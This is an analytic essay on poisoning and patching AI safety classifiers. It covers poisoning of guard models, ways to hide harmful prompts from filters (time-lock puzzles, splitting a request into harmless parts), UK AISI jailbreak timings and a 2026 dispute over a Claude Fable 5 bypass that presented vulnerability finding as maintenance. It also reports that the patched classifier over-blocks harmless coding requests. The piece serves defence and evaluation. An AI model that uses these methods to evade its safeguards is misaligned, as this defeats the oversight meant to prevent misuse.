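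Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence that measures each message's effect before the filter learns from it. The operator trains small filters with and without the message, and discards the message if including it causes too many errors on a set of test emails. In a preliminary experiment, this defence discarded every email from the broad attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks on a single future email, because the test set contained nothing like the target.

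The defence also takes much longer with a neural network. Sangfor takes six hours to train its guard model, so repeating the full training for each of the 2,740 samples in its gambling round would take almost two years. An operator would have to test samples in batches or on a much smaller model.

Real spammers have tried to train a filter to let spam through. According to Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, some of the most advanced groups reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attempts are evidence that attackers consider poisoning worthwhile, but Bursztein doesn't say how they affected the filter, so they don't show that it worked.

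Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user can contribute. Suppose 99,000 honest users file five reports each, and spammers file 500 from each of 1,000 accounts. The spammers supply just over half of all reports. With a limit of five per account, they supply 1%. They can regain influence by buying more accounts, and the limit also discards reports from honest users who file more than five. Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, which each new classifier must label correctly before release.

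Even a small share of poisoned training data may be enough to corrupt a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that the number of planted examples needed to corrupt a language model barely grows with the size of its training set, so collecting more clean data offers little protection. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied guard models that learn from reported jailbreaks and found that poisoning about 1% of the retraining data could cause mass false alarms or misses. Screening the reports first gave only partial protection.

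### Human confirmation and the delay it adds

An operator can have a person confirm each report before the classifier learns from it. In a loop like Sangfor's, where the blue team does this, the check works best at the start, before 30 examples grow into about 4,000 training samples. Each example shapes more than 130 samples on average, and a person can read 30 examples much more carefully than 4,000.

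The exploit keeps working while the operator checks the report. If attackers use it 100 times an hour, two hours of checking allow 200 more successes. If the report arrives in the evening and nobody looks at it for 12 hours, attackers succeed 1,200 times before checking starts. The operator can reduce the number of successful attacks by immediately blocking close copies of the reported text with a temporary, easily reversed rule, and retraining only after someone has confirmed the report.

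Checking every report becomes impractical when the reports come from the general public. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 reports a day would keep about ten people busy full time. A random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours to read and, if 1% of the reports were planted, would have a 95% chance of including at least one planted report.

A reader who checks only whether the labels are right would still approve all 49 emails in the earlier example, because they really are spam. To recognise the poisoning, the reader also has to ask why so many of them mention the same company, which is easier to see when software groups similar reports.

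### What operators would have to publish

Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. The list lets outsiders tell mistakes from deliberate restrictions, but they also need to know how often the mistakes happen.

For each update, an operator could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of live traffic and the same set of harmful requests, then publish how many decisions changed in each direction. In the opening example, a net gain of ten catches might consist of 14 harmful requests newly caught and four newly missed. The four matter if they belong to a type of attack that the old classifier had stopped. The operator should report the figures separately for each subject, since an average over all traffic would hide a classifier that blocks every biology student. The operator should also state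 whether false positives include requests in the safety margin, and how people decided which requests were harmless.

Each set of figures needs a version number and a date, because an operator can change a classifier without changing the model it protects. The operator could also report how much of the retraining data came from the public, the largest share from any one account, how much of the data a person confirmed, and how long confirmation took, so that others can judge the risk of poisoning.

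Attackers would learn little from such totals, but a list of the newly missed requests would help them a lot. The operator could share that list with outside testers in confidence and let the testers publish the counts.

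## Can the supply of exploits run out?

The drawbacks of patching would be easier to accept if each patch left fewer exploits to find. The supply of exploits of any given length is finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check. Researchers have given several reasons to doubt that a manageable number of patches could close every exploit that attackers are likely to find, though each reason depends on assumptions that a particular classifier may not meet.

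### A game with no last move

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which each side's best move depends on the other's. The spammer earns something for each message that gets through and pays for each change to it. If a message scores *g* above the threshold, the spammer wants the cheapest set of changes *S* that lowers its score by at least *g*:

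$$\min_S\sum_{i\in S}w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\ge g$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the cost of change *i* and Δᵢ is how much it lowers the score. In the toy filter, "free winner" scores 4.5, so *g* is 1.5. Adding "meeting" and "invoice" lowers the score by 1.8. If each added word costs 1, the spammer will add both whenever a delivered message earns more than 2.

An operator who knows the spammer's costs can work backwards. The probability of seeing a message *x*′ as spam becomes the total probability of all the spam messages that the spammer would turn into *x*′:

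$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Few spammers would write "free winner meeting invoice" if there were no filter. But a spammer who started with "free winner" would add "meeting invoice" to get past a filter, so the new filter treats the longer message as suspicious too.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words.

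| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the spammer, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the spammer, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The recovery is impressive, but the filter used the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. The spammer was also assumed to have a perfect copy of the original filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

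When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent, and the spammers dropped them. The next filter then treated them as innocent again. The spammers always had an exploit, but often an old one, which they could reuse because each new filter learned only from the latest round of mail. An operator who keeps old examples, as Sangfor does, might break this cycle.

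A game like this can also stop while the filter is still imperfect. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, an equilibrium always exists, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that in most related security games the equilibrium involves choosing at random. Suppose a spammer has two tricks, and the filter can screen for only one at a time without blocking too much legitimate mail. If both sides choose at random, half the spam gets through. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and neither needs to invent anything new. If the spammer's cost per message is more than half of what a delivered message earns, spamming is unprofitable even with this filter.

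### Why a rare error can be close to everything

A geometric argument starts from a classifier's errors on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied models that had to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Most points were very close to one the model got wrong, even when the model erred on fewer than one random point in 10 million.

This is possible because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. Suppose errors cover a share μ of the surface. They are hardest to reach if they all sit together in a cap around one pole, and even then the distance from a typical point to the nearest error is only about

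$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million increases the distance only to about 0.23. An operator who relied on improving average accuracy would therefore gain robustness very slowly.

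The calculation assumes that the classifier makes some errors, that the data are spread evenly over the sphere, and that an attacker can move in any direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness is impossible for real images. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for building a robust classifier for the two spheres, so the task allows a robust solution, though one is hard to find with ordinary training.

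Other results extend the argument beyond spheres. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, covered data from certain generative models, according to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes bounds that hold even for classifiers with no errors on ordinary inputs, because of the geometry of the problem.

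This picture doesn't apply directly to text, since a writer can't move a sentence a tiny distance in an arbitrary direction, but a similar calculation works for discrete choices. Suppose a message has 400 places where the writer can choose between two wordings, every combination serves the same purpose, and the classifier misjudges 1% of the combinations. However those errors are arranged, at least half of all versions can be turned into a misjudged one by changing at most 24 of the choices, or 6%. With 10,000 places, changing about 1% of the choices would be enough. The calculation doesn't apply if the classifier makes no errors among these versions, which robust encodings can guarantee for some texts.

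Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tested how dimension affects real text classifiers. They trained sentiment classifiers that represented each word with between 100 and 1,100 numbers, then attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. On film reviews, accuracy fell from at least 91% to between 22% and 33%, with no clear trend as the dimension grew. On tweets, accuracy under attack was higher for larger representations, at 65% with 1,100 dimensions compared with 56% with 100. The sphere argument, applied directly, would predict lower accuracy for larger representations. It probably fails here because representing each word with more numbers doesn't give the attacker more words to choose from.

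The altered film reviews also transferred poorly to other classifiers, which still classified 68% to 86% of them correctly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the difference in dimension. However, the classifier with the matching dimension was also the one the attack had targeted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of using a different model. The researchers suggest defending with a vote among classifiers of different dimensions, but they tested this only on attacks against single classifiers, and an attacker could target the vote instead.

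### Detection is no easy way out

Many defences leave the classifier alone and add a detector that rejects manipulated texts. In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that a system with a good enough detector can be converted into a classifier that withstands manipulation without rejecting anything. Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies every ordinary text, and either rejects or correctly classifies the text after someone changes up to four characters. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that withstands up to two changed characters.

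The new classifier takes the altered text and tries every text within two changes of it until the detector accepts one. It then uses the original system's label for that text. The search always succeeds because the unaltered text is within two changes. The accepted text is at most 2 + 2 = 4 changes from the unaltered one, so the label must be correct.

For a text of 200 letters, the search could cover about 12 million candidates, which is far too slow for a spam filter. The proof therefore doesn't offer a practical classifier, and it doesn't show that detection is impossible. It is mainly a reason to be suspicious of reports of a detector far more robust than any known classifier. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks written from scratch, which aren't small changes to an ordinary text, or detectors that may use evidence outside the text, such as an account's earlier queries.

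Researchers have overturned many published defences, including detectors, with adaptive attacks.

### Filters that do less work than the model

Guard models usually have to use much less computation than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) uses cryptography to show why this could matter. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. If a harmful prompt is hidden in a puzzle that the protected model has enough computing time to open but the guard model does not, the guard model cannot distinguish that prompt from an innocent one.

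The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide them, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It proves that *some* language model has this weakness, not that every model does or that anyone has exploited it in a commercial product. The assumption about speed would no longer hold if an operator let the filter compute for as long as the model, but this could double the computation needed for every request.

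The theorem also concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system does have access, so it can check for signs of harm after the model has done its computation. Ball and colleagues separately show that filtering the output is intractable in some settings, so moving the check to the answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem either.

A request can also be impossible to classify because it reveals too little of the attacker's project. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described how an attacker could split a harmful request into harmless parts. If 10,000 students a year ask the same question as one attacker, in the same words, a classifier that receives only the question must allow all 10,001 requests or block them all. More computing power doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the attacker from the students.

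This argument assumes that the attacker knows how to divide the project and combine the answers, which may be the hard part. It also doesn't rule out detecting the pattern across requests. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI lists harmful workflows made from individually permissible steps among the threats it plans for.

### When people disagree about the answer

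Some errors remain because people don't agree on what an error is. Suppose a share *q*ᵢ of users consider comment *i* abusive. Whatever the classifier decides, it will disagree with at least the smaller of the two groups. Averaged over *n* comments and all users, its rate of disagreement is at least

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(q_i,\,1-q_i)$$

If users all agree about 900 comments and split 60 to 40 over another 100, even the best possible classifier will disagree with them 4% of the time. Retraining can't remove this disagreement, and repeatedly relabelling the disputed comments only changes which users disagree with the classifier.

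The correct classification can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI offers some approved cybersecurity defenders a version of its safeguards called Daybreak Blue. With it, GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of test tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits for software flaws, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. A classifier that reads only the request can't be right for both groups, so the operator also has to check the user's identity.

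But a classifier can still be right in clear cases even if people disagree about others. In the example, it could still satisfy everyone on 900 comments. An attacker also achieves less by getting a disputed comment through than by getting through one that nearly everybody would block.

### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its experts need to break AI companies' safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied greatly. An expert using a publicly known technique got past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. The same task took more than seven hours on another system, released six months later, and required a new jailbreak.

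The two times differ by a factor of about 42, but each comes from a single search. If the systems were equally hard to break and jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. The second system was therefore probably harder to break, especially since the known technique was no longer enough. However, a comparison of two selected systems is not evidence of a steady trend.

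Later tests focused on cybersecurity and don't show the times continuing to rise.

| System | Misuse tested | Time taken by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours for single requests, about 2 days for multi-step tasks |
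| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. For Fable 5, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the testers never got the model to complete a long malicious task. UK AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness, because the testing period was short and the methods were still changing.

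How long it takes to find an exploit also depends on the attacker's access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels, none of which a real attacker would have. Better tools can also shorten the search, even if the safeguards don't change. UK AISI introduced an automated attack in February 2026, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

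Progress has also depended on what the operator chose to protect. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a UK AISI researcher reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability explaining only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It concludes that the effort companies put into their defences matters most. Exploits can evidently become harder to find, but this doesn't happen automatically as models improve.

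You can't tell how many exploits are left from how much longer it takes to find one, because operators tend to close the easy ones first. A 40-fold increase in the average search time could mean that a few easy exploits had disappeared while thousands of hard ones remained. It would mean that 97.5% of exploits had gone only if all of them were equally easy to find, since the average wait for the next one would then be inversely proportional to the number remaining.

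### The record of spam filtering

Email operators have faced new exploits for more than two decades. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spammers inserting innocent words, breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and finding new tricks once filters recognised these. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) reports that classifiers still got worse as spammers changed tactics. Its remedy was a group of classifiers that could detect their own decline and retrain without human help, which reduced the number of retraining rounds. In 2023, Google was still redesigning Gmail's filter to resist disguised words.

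Email remained usable throughout. Providers' counts of blocked spam don't measure how much gets through, but even a large number of misses can be tolerable. If Gmail missed one spam message for every thousand of the nearly 10 million it blocks each minute, about 14 million would arrive each day. Divided equally among a billion people, that would be one message per person roughly every ten weeks.

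Several features of spam help the defender. Most spam does little harm per message, and spammers have to send a great many messages to make money, which gives the operator many chances to notice a new trick. Recipients also report what the filter missed, and spammers give up when disguising a message costs more than it earns, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game. The history of spam filtering is therefore good evidence about high-volume abuse but poor evidence about weapons, where one answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

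### Imperfect classifiers, closed exploits and low harm

People who argue about patching often confuse three claims that can all be true of the same system: that no classifier is perfect, that an operator can close a given exploit, and that an operator can keep the total harm low.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6 shows how an operator can close individual exploits without exhausting the supply. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best one it found, unlike some earlier jailbreaks, hardly reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks while using the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, it initially solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing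 and expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

New exploits can keep appearing even after old ones have almost entirely stopped working. GPT-6 Astra seems harder to attack. On a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at severe biological misuse, its defence succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. Four private testing organisations also found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that the jailbroken model still be able to do useful work. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own search, where it had access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders don't have.

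Total harm depends on how often attacks succeed, how much damage each does, and what other systems attackers can use. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available in systems with weak safeguards or none. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems can still provide time to prepare for this, an "adaptation buffer". During that time, a classifier with known weaknesses can prevent a lot of harm if most attackers can't exploit them.

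### Measuring the supply

Two independent teams could estimate how many exploits a classifier has by attacking the same frozen version with the same access. They would count two exploits as one if a single patch closed both. If each team found 20 and they had five in common, the capture-recapture formula would give an estimated total of 20 × 20/5 = 80. If they had none in common, the total would probably be more than about 150. Both figures are best read as minimums, because the teams may tend to miss the same exploits.

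The operator could then patch the exploits and have new teams repeat the search with the same tools and time limit. If the supply were running out, the wait for the next exploit should grow. If there were 20 exploits at the start, all equally easy to find, patching ten would double the average wait, but if there were 1,000, patching ten would add only 1%. The operator could therefore detect a small supply after a few rounds but couldn't distinguish a large one from an endless one.

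The teams should also try every new exploit on the old version. If many work only on the patched classifier, patching is creating exploits as well as removing them, and the supply may never run out. To learn whether this matters to users, the operator would need to track successful attacks in live traffic and the damage they did, since a classifier with 1,000 unused exploits does less harm than one with a single exploit in wide use.

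## Which exploits need fixing? The Claude Fable 5 dispute of 2026

An operator that can't fix every exploit at once has to decide which are urgent. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single exploit in Claude Fable 5, and the dispute took the model offline for nearly three weeks.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to block access to the model's most dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had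 attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 would identify software vulnerabilities if they presented the task as ordinary maintenance. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

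On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

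Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

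### The case for closing the hole first

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, defended the order in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises his argument that the bypass could hardly be minor, because only Fable's guardrails separated a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

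Some of Anthropic's statements supported this case. When it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards. It said it had "yet to develop" them and knew of no other developer that had. Officials could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had developed them by June 9.

The two sides dispute whether Anthropic refused to act. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it ever refused to fix anything. The bypass may not have been the only motive for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links it to suspicions that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.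 Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

### The reply that weaker models could do the same

Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an exploit, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warned that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no company could release a new model.

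Officials were not persuaded. According to Fortune, they maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, regardless of what other models could do. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they planted. She thought the model had done what defenders need every day, which is to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying to fix it would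 only make the model worse for defence.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) also gives the counterargument that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

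Others shared parts of both positions. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked because a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner said that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards.

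### An easy test proves little either way

Both sides drew stronger conclusions from Amazon's report than it could support. Weaker models could find the software flaws it described, so the report didn't show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But because the test was easy, it couldn't show that the bypass worked only for easy tasks. If the same approach would also have made Fable 5 search a well-defended program for flaws that no other public model could find, the officials were right to worry.

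Fox Business reported that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Neither statement came with results on harder tasks. An assessor could test the claims by collecting 100 tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 doesn't, then giving them to Fable 5 using the bypass. If Fable 5 completed none, the true success rate on such tasks would probably be below 3%. If it completed 80, the bypass would have removed most of the protection. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it measured how well GPT-5.6 solved cybersecurity tasks with and without a jailbreak.

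Anthropic said the bypass reached only into the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. That seems right for most of what Amazon found, but less so for the code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits, which it classes as "high-risk dual use". By that standard, the classifiers made at least one real mistake, even if Haiku 4.5 would have written the same code.

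The list also makes the classifiers' task very hard. They should allow searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and block searches for those that only Fable 5 can find. But a classifier can't tell from a request which kind the code contains, because nobody knows until the search is over. The correct decision on a request can also change when a competitor releases a better model.

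### What "over 99%" covers

The new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so CAISI apparently thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had judged inadequate.

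The figure is good evidence that Anthropic closed the exploit it targeted, as the officials had asked. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also reported how many prompts it tried. Even with no failures, a tester needs about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%.

It is much weaker evidence about other techniques. Suppose ten ways of disguising the same request each worked half the time, and the patch now stops 99% of attempts with one of them. Someone who knows only the published technique will almost always fail, but someone who knows all ten can switch to another and succeed nearly as often as before. The patch was still useful because the press had made this technique famous. An attacker who studies the new classifier could also find a variant that it misses, as Lee and colleagues did after patching LADE.

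When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities in the code from Amazon's report, so the patch may not change the answers much in those cases. It matters only when Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 can't. The patch therefore makes most sense if the officials were right that the technique could do more than Amazon's examples showed.

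Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. If one coding request in 100,000 used the technique, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would divert about 100 ordinary requests for every bypass it stopped. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this harm, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can carry on with other models.

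Her warning about the downsides proved correct, but she was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the reported technique. Anthropic also later lifted part of the restriction. By September, it was allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so something close to the June exploit was now permitted.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

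| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

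The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the resulting level, for example if no quick fix exists or if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but can't lower it.

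If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known jailbreak that works the first time on dozens of tasks would get a high total score even if it produced only what anyone can read in a textbook.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the severity high. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw, so its severity level would drop to CJS-0.

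By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, that bypass would also be CJS-0, no matter how easy it was to use or how many people had read about it. By the officials' account, the gain was high. The scale would therefore not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test how large the gain was.

The zero rule also has a weakness when several companies use it. Suppose two companies' models can both help with the same attack, and attackers can get past both classifiers. Each company can point to the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero, so neither fixes anything, even though fixing both would leave attackers without a model to use. A better baseline would be what attackers can do with tools that nobody can patch or withdraw, such as models they can download and run themselves. The argument for a zero score was stronger in Fable's case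 than in this example, because the matching models included a Chinese one that a US order couldn't switch off.

### Lessons from software flaws

The CJS scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, but the two measure different things. Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10 because an attacker who finds an unpatched server can take it over. A jailbreak that gets a model to point out Log4Shell is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing to what attackers already know. A company could therefore need to fix a flaw in its own servers immediately, even if the jailbreak through which it was found needs no fix.

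CVSS has given security teams a common language, but Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against copying the way people have used it. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing flaws largely by CVSS score, which doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government's cybersecurity agency has since switched to a decision method that includes such factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

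The CJS axes cover how easily people could use a jailbreak, but not how often they do. An AI company can check this more easily than most software vendors can, because attackers send their prompts to its servers. As soon as someone reports a technique, the company can search its recent logs for it, and prioritize one that 500 accounts have tried over one that only the reporter has used.

Resilient Cyber also objects that a jailbreak's severity depends on where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters little in a customer service chatbot but a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers. The model's developer often doesn't know which a customer has built, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most organisations never did with CVSS.

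### When small exploits add up

Rating jailbreaks one at a time can hide what they do together. For example, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two flaws with a hijacking technique. The draft scale lets an assessor raise a jailbreak's level when it can be combined with other open findings. This works only if the company keeps CJS-0 findings on the list, because a jailbreak that is useless alone may supply a step that another one needs.

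Comparing models on separate steps can be misleading too. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a weaker model succeeds at each one 70% of the time, while a jailbroken stronger model succeeds 95% of the time. An assessor who asks only whether the weaker model can do each step may record no capability gain. But the weaker model's chance of completing all ten steps is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, compared with 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for the stronger one. This matters for Mythos, which Kahn describes as notable for finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them together by itself. Assessors should compare models on whole attacks as well as on single steps.

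Many small findings can also add up to a large risk without interacting. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, 64 unrelated CJS-1 findings carry as much risk as one CJS-4. A company that responds only to high scores would leave all 64 open.

### Who should do the scoring

A developer knows its own system best. Only Anthropic, for example, could readily compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos 5 to see how much the bypass unlocked. But the developer also has a strong interest in a low score, because a high one may mean a recall or months of complaints about false alarms. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, and would prefer to give the scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author, a founding member of that project, acknowledges the bias.

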